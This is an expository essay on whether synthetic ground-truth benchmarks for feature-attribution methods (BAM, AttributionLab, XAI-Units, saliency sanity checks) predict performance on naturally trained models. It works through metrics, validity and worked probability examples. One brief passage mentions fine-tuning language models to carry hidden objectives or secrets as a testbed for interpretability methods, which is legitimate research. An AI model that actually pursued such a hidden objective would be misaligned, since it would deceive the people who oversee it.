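# Do synthetic ground-truth benchmarks for interpretability methods predict results on naturally trained models?

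## How synthetic ground-truth benchmarks work, and what it means for their results to carry over

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training data, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why the network called a photograph a dog just by reading them. Researchers have built many methods that produce explanations. They often test these explanations with synthetic ground-truth benchmarks, which score a method on cases where researchers set the right answer in advance. People then use the same methods on models that have no known right answer, and it is unclear how well the benchmark scores predict the methods' accuracy there.

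Most of the work on this question concerns feature attribution. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with D parts and returns D numbers, the i-th of which estimates how much part i mattered to the output f(x). The parts may be pixels, image patches, words, or spreadsheet columns. The numbers form a saliency map when drawn over an image, with bright areas where the scores are high.

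If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a saliency map that highlights the hull will look sensible to most people but mislead them about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

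We can catch the error about the boats only if we already know that the network uses the water. Nobody has that knowledge for a naturally trained model, which is why people want an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, they judge faithfulness with proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

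Experiments on the natural model help somewhat. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names therefore mattered, but they are only one cause of one behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases, and they do not treat their own written explanations as ground truth because many probably miss something important.

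### A worked example: BAM

The alternative is to build a case where the answer is known. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *BIM*, with a benchmark they later renamed BAM, the name most of the literature uses. They pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs, into photographs of scenes, such as bamboo forests, at random positions and at roughly a third to a half of the scene's size. The cut-outs came from a collection of photographs that records which pixels belong to which object. Ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene gave 100,000 images, each with an object label and a scene label.

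Yang and Kim then trained two classifiers on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so the dog does not help the scene classifier tell whether the picture shows a bamboo forest. If a saliency map for the scene classifier marks the dog as important, that is a false positive.

That argument concerns only the data, so Yang and Kim also tested how the networks used it. On the full images, the object classifier was right 91.1% of the time and the scene classifier 94.0%. With the objects removed, the object classifier fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene classifier stayed at 93.6%. With the scenes greyed out instead, the object classifier scored 93.1% and the scene classifier 9.8%. They also compared the scene classifier's outputs on each image with and without the object.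 When its answer stayed the same, the difference was typically close to zero.

Yang and Kim also built a graded version, training a new scene classifier each time as they increased the number of scene classes containing the dog from one to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forest scenes, it was a useful clue, and removing it cut accuracy on those scenes from 97% to 78%, whereas removing it barely lowered accuracy when it appeared in every class. A good method should therefore attribute less importance to the dog as more classes contain it.

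Yang and Kim turn maps into scores by averaging the attribution over the object's pixels. Their three metrics all rely on comparisons rather than on a single average. If a metric only required a low average when the object is irrelevant, a useless method that gives zero to every pixel would score best. Methods also use different scales, so a value of 0.3 may be high for one and low for another.

The model contrast score compares the two classifiers on the same images:

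model contrast score = (average attribution to the object in the object classifier) − (average attribution to the object in the scene classifier)

A faithful method should give the object a lot of credit in the first and little in the second, so higher is better.

The input dependence rate also uses the scene classifier. It compares two versions of each image, one with the pasted object and one with the original scene in its place, and measures the share of images in which the region gets less credit when it contains the object. The region should get less credit in that case because the object is irrelevant, while the patch of scene it covers may be relevant. Random regions score 50%.

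For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjust a picture of a dog until adding it to an image barely changes the classifier's output, though a person can still see the dog clearly. Since the output hardly changes, the explanation should hardly change either. The metric is the share of images in which attribution to the dog's region changes by less than 10%. It does not require the pasted data and works on any model whose gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes in the input) a researcher can compute, including naturally trained models. However, its ground truth is weaker, because an unchanged output may mean either that the model ignored the dog or that the dog supplied evidence in both directions that cancelled out.

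Yang and Kim tested six attribution methods on individual images, and a seventh method, TCAV, which scores how much a whole concept such as "dog" matters for a class. TCAV and GradCAM did much better than the other methods on model contrast and followed the graded series most closely. GradCAM works from the network's last convolutional layer and produces coarse blobs. Guided Backpropagation, which passes signals backwards through the network to the pixels, highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the dog mattered.

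GradCAM also did well on the other two metrics, as did the plain gradient, the simplest method. The remaining methods did badly on the computer-adjusted dog, marking it as important in over 80% of images. Some of them, such as Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, multiply by the input's pixel values, so a visible dog tends to appear in the map whether or not the model relied on it.

These findings are useful, but they cover only particular mistakes. All three metrics test for false positives, so a method could miss much of what the model used and still score well. Yang and Kim also computed the model contrast scores on 10,000 images but the other two metrics on only 100, and they chose the 10% threshold by eye. The metrics also rank methods differently, with the plain gradient scoring high on the two input metrics and low on model contrast.

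People disagree about whether BAM offers full ground truth. *XAI-Units* (2025), a later benchmark, lists BAM in a comparison table as synthetic but without ground truth. A likely reason is that BAM establishes what the scene classifier does not need, but not which parts of the bamboo it uses. BAM can therefore show that a map makes a particular error, but it can't show that a map is correct.

### How realistic the test cases are

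BAM sits somewhere in the middle of a range. From the most artificial to the least, it runs roughly like this:

- Hand-set weights. Researchers compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, and the network then runs exactly that program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites several projects of this kind.
- Models trained on synthetic data. Liu and colleagues draw the inputs from a known probability distribution, compute the labels with a formula of their choosing, and train an ordinary model on the result.
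- Semi-natural data. Real images or text, altered to contain a planted feature, as in BAM.
- Behaviours planted in pretrained models. Researchers take a language model that has already learned from ordinary text and train it a little further so that it has a quirk, such as a hidden objective or a secret. A method does well if it helps an investigator find the quirk.
- Naturally trained models, with nothing planted.

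The order is rough because the cases differ in several ways at once. BAM's pictures look odd, but Yang and Kim built its classifiers by taking a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and retraining all its layers. A technique mentioned in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* falls between the first two entries because it forces a conventional network, during training, to follow an explanation fixed beforehand.

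Cases further down the list look more like the models people care about, but their ground truth is harder to obtain. Liu and colleagues call this "a trade-off between data realism and ground truth availability". In their own synthetic benchmark, they know the distribution of the inputs, so they can compute exactly how a trained model's output changes on average when any set of features is missing. From that they calculate each feature's Shapley value, its share of the credit for a prediction, by averaging its effect over every possible combination of the other features. On real data, the same calculation needs conditional distributions that researchers can only approximate, sometimes very poorly.

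### Internal and external validity

A conclusion about natural models drawn from a benchmark score can go wrong in two ways, which social scientists call failures of internal and external validity. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to experiments on large AI models. A result has internal validity if it reflects a real cause within the experiment, and external validity if it also holds for the model the researchers wanted to learn about.

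For a benchmark with planted features, internal validity depends on whether the stated ground truth is true of the model under test. This is hardly in doubt when the weights are set by hand, but it needs evidence when the model is trained, because a trained model may not use the planted feature. BAM's removal check provides fairly good evidence. The scene classifier kept 98.3% of its correct answers after the objects were removed, which shows that it can do without them. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores them in every picture, since in the other 1.7% of cases either the object or its removal changed the answer. Some recent work builds the check into the benchmark. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs its ground truth to match the behaviour of the model being explained, and it reports significant limitations in nine widely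 used methods.

External validity is how far a result carries over to naturally trained models. A benchmark can have excellent internal validity and still lack it. The scene classifier may make no use of the dog, and a method may wrongly report that it does, but that error may be specific to pasted dogs. Yang and Kim write that the unnatural look of some images does not affect their findings, since the pasted pixels serve only to mark out a region. That seems right as a defence of the benchmark's ground truth, but it is a less convincing reason to expect the same error rates elsewhere. A cut-out has a hard outline, so a method that favours edges might do worse on pasted dogs than on dogs photographed in a forest. Artificiality limits external validity only where it changes how the methods perform.

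König and colleagues point out that experiments on small stand-in models can never show by themselves that the results extend to the large model; someone has to run further experiments at the larger scale. In the work they discuss, that is expensive but possible. One group predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, then checked the prediction against the large model. The problem is harder in interpretability, because a researcher who pays for the large model still has no ground truth to check a method's results against.

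### Pass or fail, level, and order

A benchmark result can "carry over" to naturally trained models in at least three senses. A method that passes on the benchmark may also pass on natural models. Its score may stay about the same, so that a method that is right 80% of the time on planted features is right about 80% of the time on natural ones. Or the ranking of methods may stay the same, so that the best method on the benchmark is also the best on natural models. A result can easily carry over in one sense but not another, and people who argue about benchmarks do not always have the same sense in mind.

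The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for four invented methods, with a pass mark of 0.5. The two right-hand columns show two possible sets of results on natural data.

| Method | Synthetic test | Natural data, outcome 1 | Natural data, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In outcome 1 the methods that ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 on the synthetic test rank 2, 1, 4, 3. Spearman's correlation puts a number on how well two rankings agree. For each method, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With n methods, the correlation is

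1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Each method moved by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. On this scale, 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. With only four methods, 0.6 is weak evidence that the rankings are related. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and 5 of those agree with the original order at least this well, so a random order would produce 0.6 or higher about one time in five. The pass/fail results carry over perfectly, with A and B passing both times and C and D failing, and the average score is also unchanged.

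In outcome 2, every score halves. The methods keep the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But no method passes any more, and someone who picked A because it scored highest on the benchmark is using a tool that scores 0.40.

Which sense matters depends on the use. A researcher choosing one of four methods needs the order to carry over. An auditor deciding whether to believe what a method reports about a particular model needs the level, or at least the pass mark, to carry over, because a ranking can be perfect even if the best method is usually wrong.

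Benchmark rankings may carry over better than absolute scores. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) conclude that claims about rank have better support than claims about absolute error. One of their cases is image classifiers tested on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for identifying what is in a photograph. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure. The classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their rankings held. On one version of the new test, none of the top thirteen classifiers from the old test moved by more than one place.

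How far this extends beyond ImageNet varies a good deal. In medical prediction, *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on randomly generated tasks and on clinically meaningful ones, and found 91% ranking agreement between the two within one hospital database. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four systems that look for debris on roads in drone images. All four scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, in the same order, though the data could firmly settle only three of the six pairwise comparisons. (Synthetic tests, then, are not always the easier ones.)

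The evidence from seismology is less reassuring. *SPBench* (2026) ranked methods for cleaning up seismic recordings on synthetic and on field data. It compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of methods that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The correlation was 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling in missing traces and 0.38 for suppressing ground waves. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Spearman correlations; outcome 1 in the table has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.33. Even so, for filling in missing traces, none of the top three methods on synthetic data were in the top three on field data.

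Even on synthetic data, the ranking of attribution methods can change with the metric, and their scores can change with the data. Liu and colleagues scored several methods on one small network with five metrics. A method called breakDown came last at matching the true Shapley values but first on monotonicity, which checks whether adding features in order of their claimed importance has the expected effect. On simple data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 for faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues measure as the correlation between a feature's attribution and the effect of removing it. When they made the features almost perfectly correlated, the faithfulness score of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each prediction, fell by as much as 90%. A claim that a ranking or score carries over therefore needs to specify the metric and the synthetic data behind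 it.

In all the comparisons from other fields, researchers could score methods on both the synthetic benchmark and the real task. For attribution on naturally trained models, the right-hand columns of the table are blank. Researchers can fill them only with substitutes, such as deletion tests, which remove the parts of an input that a method scored highly and check whether the output changes. If a synthetic benchmark and a substitute rank the methods differently, the benchmark's results may not carry over or the substitute may be flawed, and researchers can't tell which from the correlation between them.

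## The case that passing a controlled test is necessary but not sufficient

Many researchers who build synthetic benchmarks agree that a good score does not prove a method works on naturally trained models. They defend the benchmarks as a way to rule out bad methods. If a method gives wrong explanations in a simple case where people can check them, there is little reason to trust it in a complicated case where they can't.

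Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), where they wanted explanation methods to work on linear models, the simplest neural networks, before anyone relied on them for networks with millions of weights. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) applies the same requirement to LIME. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and recommends treating tests on such models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Yang and Kim offer BAM as a pre-check that needs few resources, and Liu and colleagues advise developing new methods on their synthetic data, then running trials with people on real data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* reports several deficiencies on datasets with planted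 features and treats them as further evidence against the same methods on ordinary datasets.

### One failure against any number of passes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give the argument its most exact form. Developers usually present attribution methods as model-agnostic, meaning that they should work on any model of some broad type. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take a class of models F, a dataset D, a measure of faithfulness M and a threshold γ. An attribution method A is model-agnostically faithful if

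M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F

The method may do better on some models than on others, but its score has to reach the threshold on all of them.

A single model on which the score falls below γ refutes that claim, but passing on any number of models doesn't prove it, because a class such as "convolutional image classifiers" has infinitely many members. Zhang and colleagues therefore use their test only to reject methods.

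The refutation works only if the researcher can measure faithfulness correctly on the model, which is hard when the model is trained. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that a method may score badly on a trained model because the method is wrong or because the model learned something other than the planted feature.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one for each class, to show that a model may not use all the planted features. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network reached 100% accuracy. It was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but when shown only the centre objects its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Someone designing a benchmark would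 count both objects in each image as ground truth, and so would penalise a method that correctly left out the centre objects.

The 50% score is one right answer out of two images, and a network trained on so little data is hardly typical. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses every planted feature, but it doesn't measure how often networks ignore one. Some benchmark designers still assume that the network uses the planted feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Because the background does not predict the class, the paper assumes that the model relies on the shape.

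### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network takes an image and outputs which colour has the most pixels. Each image contains four patches (triangles, squares or circles of random size), each with its own colour, on a very dark grey background. Each pixel inside a patch has a 50% chance of getting the patch's colour and otherwise stays grey.

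The network uses only ordinary components. The main one is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For whole numbers x, the expression

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Combining two of these gives a detector for one particular number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

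A computer stores a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

If the target is the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel with a blue value of 1 instead of 0 gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and a final step called softmax turns the four totals into probabilities.

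The design determines each pixel's ground-truth value. Pixels of the winning colour get +1, since each adds one to the winner's total. Pixels of the other three colours get −1, since each adds one to a competing total, and background pixels get 0. These values are exact for the totals but only approximate for the softmax probabilities. If orange leads by 100 pixels, its probability is almost exactly 100%, and removing one orange pixel barely changes it.

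Trained networks can behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues imitate this by adding channels that switch on when a pixel is neither a target colour nor the background grey. Random connections feed these channels into the counting layers, so an unfamiliar colour changes the counts unpredictably. Pure black (0, 0, 0) has this effect, although a person can barely tell it from the background grey (20, 20, 20).

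### How the methods did

Zhang and colleagues score a map by its precision, the share of its total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, the share of the ground truth that it covers. They combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The pass mark in their main results is 0.5.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | when scored on all relevant pixels, ignoring sign | when scored on positive or negative pixels alone |
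| LIME | with image segments from the SAM or Quickshift algorithm | with segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients | with the background grey as its baseline | with black as its baseline |
| Occlusion | with the background grey as its baseline | with black as its baseline |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | when scored on positive pixels only | (these methods cannot mark negative pixels) |

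Several of these results depend on a setting more than on the method. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline image, which represents "nothing there", to the real one. Users often choose a black baseline, but black is an unfamiliar colour here. LIME divides an image into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so its precision is limited by the segments. With segments from SAM, LIME also passed at a stricter threshold of 0.6, where it failed with segments from Quickshift. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got their direction wrong, although its designers meant it to tell the two directions apart.

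Zhang and colleagues also ran the methods on VGG16, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs, and saw similar patterns. DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and LIME's maps looked cleaner with SAM. These results are suggestive at best, because nobody knows which pixels VGG16 uses, and a cleaner map may look more plausible without being more accurate.

The pass mark is lenient, so passing this test is weak evidence. A map that covers every relevant pixel reaches an F1 of 0.5 even if two-thirds of its attribution falls on irrelevant ones. Suppose a method ignores the network and marks every pixel that isn't background grey. Every coloured pixel matters in one direction or the other, so this map would get a perfect score when sign doesn't count, which is the comparison DeepSHAP passed. It would also pass on positive pixels alone in any image where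 the winning colour makes up at least a third of the coloured pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check three metrics that researchers use when they have no ground truth: deletion tests, insertion tests (which add pixels to a blank image, starting with either the highest- or lowest-scored) and Sensitivity-N (which removes random groups of pixels). They ranked eight methods by F1 and compared that order with each metric's ranking. They report Spearman correlations of 0.47, 0.02 and 0.65, respectively, for the network that reacts to unseen colours, and 0.61, 0.42 and 0.81 for one that doesn't. They conclude that such metrics become unreliable when removing pixels creates unfamiliar inputs.

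The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers are poor evidence for it. The F1 ranking covers only positive pixels for one network and all relevant pixels for the other. Deletion tests rank the eight methods identically on both networks, so the change in their correlation with F1 comes entirely from the different F1 rankings. The reported correlations also don't match the rankings in the appendix, which give −0.19, −0.36 and 0.02 for the network that reacts to unseen colours, and 0.67, 0.76 and 0.43 for the one that doesn't.

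### Which models the claim covers

One failure on a hand-built network disproves the claim that a method is faithful on every model in a set F, provided F includes that network. But this counts against the method only if someone makes that claim. It is hard to choose F so that both conditions hold and the result still matters.

If F contains every convolutional network, it includes the colour counter, because Zhang and colleagues built their networks from standard layers. One of their designs has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, while ResNet-8, a small conventional network, has 10 layers and 1.2 million weights. But a claim about every convolutional network is so strong that it can be refuted without a benchmark.

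Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this sort in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are "complete" and "linear", including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

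These methods take account of how the model behaves far from the input, at the baseline. Changing a model's behaviour far from the input, while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed, can therefore give a feature any attribution. For example, two models that assess loan applications could give an applicant's credit score the same attribution even though, near that applicant, a higher score raises the chance of approval in one model and lowers it in the other. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model it came from. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over a moderately rich class of models, such a person can do no better than guess.

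The theorem is about how well a method predicts what happens when a feature changes, which is a different measure from the F1 score for coloured pixels. Still, it proves that these two methods are not informative about every network, even if they are described as "model-agnostic".

Most users need a method that works on networks trained on real data, so they don't need that claim. If F contains only those networks, the claim matters, but the colour counter is no longer in F. Changing an orange pixel's blue value from 0 to 1 switches the detector's output from 1 to 0, even though a person can't see the difference. A network trained on photographs is unlikely to do the same, and such sudden jumps may be especially difficult to handle with gradient-based methods.

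*XAI-Units* compares hand-built networks with networks trained on the same tasks, and gives direct evidence that how a network implements a task can affect a method's accuracy. In one task, a feature can cancel the effect of another. Three gradient-based methods (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient) all had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network, but 0.061, 0.060 and 0.108 respectively on the trained networks. This is likely because the hand-built network cancels a feature by pushing a hidden unit's gradient to zero, which removes the gradient these methods rely on, whereas a trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units.

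That is an exception, since most methods in *XAI-Units* did worse on the trained networks. But a trained network may not follow the intended rule exactly, so some of the error may come from an incorrect ground truth rather than from the method.

Training a network on synthetic data makes it less artificial, but it may still not be representative of naturally trained models. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) notes that a large network trained on a synthetic task may learn a simpler function than real applications require. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses realism for methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, by providing transformers that contain a known circuit but have weights and internal activity similar to those of naturally trained ones.

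### The defenders' reply

*XAI-Units* concedes that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world results, but gives three reasons for using them. First, no other approach guarantees that the model follows the intended rule. Second, the rules imitate real situations, such as features that conflict or interact. Third, the benchmark also includes trained networks, so researchers can compare results with and without that guarantee.

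The appeal to real situations seems the most promising, because it relies on a claim about causes rather than about all models. If researchers know why a method failed on the toy model, they can check whether natural models share that cause. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) makes this argument for synthetic tests of concept bottleneck models, which predict human-nameable concepts and then use them to predict a label. In its tests of automation, a decision is valid only if many conditions hold at once. The paper argues that its findings should carry over to checking documents, which has the same requirement, but warns against treating a good score as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

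Sometimes the cause of a failure is certain to carry over to natural models. On one hand-built network in *XAI-Units*, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, where a correct method should score zero. The cause was a mistake in the code of Captum, a widely used software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Anyone who used the faulty code in the same way on a natural model had the same problem.

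In other cases someone has to look. Kindermans and colleagues began with a model that has two inputs. The first is the quantity of interest y plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone:

x₁ = y + ε  
x₂ = ε

The best linear model subtracts the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A method that measures importance by the weights, as gradients do for a linear model, ranks the two inputs equally, though the second contains no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues then tested whether something similar happens in VGG16 by comparing the direction given by its neurons' weights with a direction learned from data. The learned direction captured more of the information in the input. They took this as a sign that much of the network's computation also consists of cancelling distractions.

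That is a good way to connect a toy to a natural network, but whether the toy shows a failure of faithfulness is debatable. The model does use x₂, because raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. Equal importance therefore fairly describes what the model responds to, even though it misdescribes where the data contain information about y. A toy failure is a warning only if the benchmark measures what the user wants to know.

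Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks and found the failure that their theory had established only for the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed individual features, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about larger regions.

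### The dispute as two probabilities

If failing on a toy model is evidence against a method rather than proof, the strength of that evidence depends on how often methods that are faithful on natural models pass the test and how often unfaithful methods pass it. Nobody knows either rate, so the figures here are invented.

Suppose that 30% of methods are faithful on natural models, that 95% of those pass the test, and that 60% of the others pass too. Out of 1,000 methods:

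- 300 are faithful, of which 285 pass and 15 fail.
- 700 are not, of which 420 pass and 280 fail.

Altogether 705 methods pass, and 285 of them are faithful, or about 40%. Of the 295 that fail, 15 are faithful, or about 5%. A pass raises the chance that a method is faithful from 30% to 40%, while a failure lowers it to 5%. This is the pattern that people have in mind when they call a test necessary but not sufficient. (A strictly necessary test would be one that every faithful method passes, so that a failure lowered the chance to zero.)

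The next table keeps the starting figure of 30% and varies the two pass rates.

| Faithful methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance of being faithful after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |
| 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 70% | 10% | 75% | 12.5% |

If faithful methods pass only 60% of the time, the same as the others, the result carries no information. Below 60%, a pass counts against a method and a failure in its favour. The general rule uses odds, the chance that a method is faithful divided by the chance that it isn't:

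odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of faithful methods / pass rate of the others)

For a failure, the failure rates take the place of the pass rates.

Defenders of synthetic tests are in effect claiming that the first column is close to 100%. That is reasonable if synthetic cases are easier than natural ones but otherwise similar. SMERF, another benchmark, uses the same reasoning to claim that synthetic scores are an optimistic upper bound. Critics doubt that the figure is so high because a faithful method can fail for reasons that exist only in the synthetic model, as the gradient-based methods may have done on the hand-built network in *XAI-Units*.

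The second column depends on how hard it is for an unfaithful method to pass the test. This strongly affects how informative a pass is, but the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" leaves it out. In the last row, faithful methods often fail, so passing is far from necessary. Yet a pass multiplies the odds that a method is faithful by seven, while a failure only divides them by three. With the original figures, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and a failure divides them by eight. A failure shifts the odds by a larger factor than a pass whenever faithful methods pass more often than unfaithful ones and the two pass rates add up to more than 100%.

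Measuring either rate directly would require methods already known to be faithful or unfaithful on natural models, but researchers can look for features of a test that would shift the rates. In the colour-counting task, a map that marks everything except the background passes without using the network, which raises the second rate. GradCAM's smooth maps may suit photographs, where relevant pixels tend to lie together, but they lose precision on patches in which half the pixels are background. The test could therefore fail a good method, which would lower the first rate. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing GradCAM with a smoothed version of the ground truth.

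## The case that synthetic benchmarks mislead

Critics of synthetic benchmarks make four separate charges:

- Wrongful rejection. A method fails because of a quirk of the toy task, though it would work on natural models.
- Circular design. The benchmark's data or scoring rests on a method's own assumptions, so the method is bound to do well.
- False assurance. Planted features are much easier to find than natural ones.
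- Misdirected effort. Researchers improve their methods in ways that help only on the benchmark.

Wrongful rejection means that fewer faithful methods pass a test, and false assurance means that more unfaithful ones do. Circular design and misdirected effort can unintentionally bias a benchmark towards particular methods.

### Wrongful rejection

A well-known dispute of this kind concerns a test that has a right answer but no planted feature. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed "sanity checks" for saliency maps. The main check compares a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same architecture with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the method's map shows little about what the trained network learned. An edge detector would fail because its output depends only on the image. Adebayo and colleagues ran the check on ImageNet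 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The plain gradient passed and Guided Backpropagation failed, although the two methods differ only in that Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network's ReLU units.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks may cause this failure. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. Even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, so its map highlights the digit. A correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, because that network classifies digits. The match between the two maps therefore doesn't show whether the method works. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where a picture typically shows one centred object.

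In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learned, and it also determines which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld correct for this by averaging over all the tasks t that an image x could have come from:

effect of the network on the map = sum over t of P(t | x) × (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′))

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original check used only the natural task, so its sum has a single term. If that term is near zero but the term for another task is large, the method does respond to the network.

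They then designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one, they removed the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation's map for this network clearly differed from its map for the random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

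The last task used pairs of ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of classes. The network had to name the object from the first group and ignore the other, and it was about 77% accurate. When the pair was an espresso and a baboon, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso, while their maps for the random network marked both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. They also worry that a check both methods pass is too weak to be much use.

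This is good evidence that the choice of task can reverse a conclusion about a method, but it is an awkward example for critics of synthetic tests, because the natural tasks seem to have misled researchers and the method passed on the artificial ones. The evidence also consists only of example maps, with no score. Guided Backpropagation did badly on BAM, which has a similar design but scores methods numerically. The results differ either because the tasks differ or because a few example maps can miss errors that show up in an average over thousands of images.

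Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found other reasons a good method can score poorly on the sanity check. They ran a deletion test on three networks trained on ImageNet, replacing the highest-scored image patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although all three scored higher on the sanity check.

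Part of the explanation is that the check compares maps using SSIM, an image similarity index that depends on how much the two maps vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together, so a method that outputs pure noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which helps the plain gradient pass.

The check also assumes that randomising a network changes everything about it. Researchers usually randomise from the top layer down, leaving the lower layers unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have connections that skip over layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original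 ones. In these cases a faithful map should stay partly the same, so a less faithful method can score better.

Binder and colleagues would keep the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the map changes at all, but would not use it to rank methods. They acknowledge that their blurring test doesn't provide ground truth either, because it also gives the network altered images, but the arguments about noise and unchanged layers don't depend on the blurring test.

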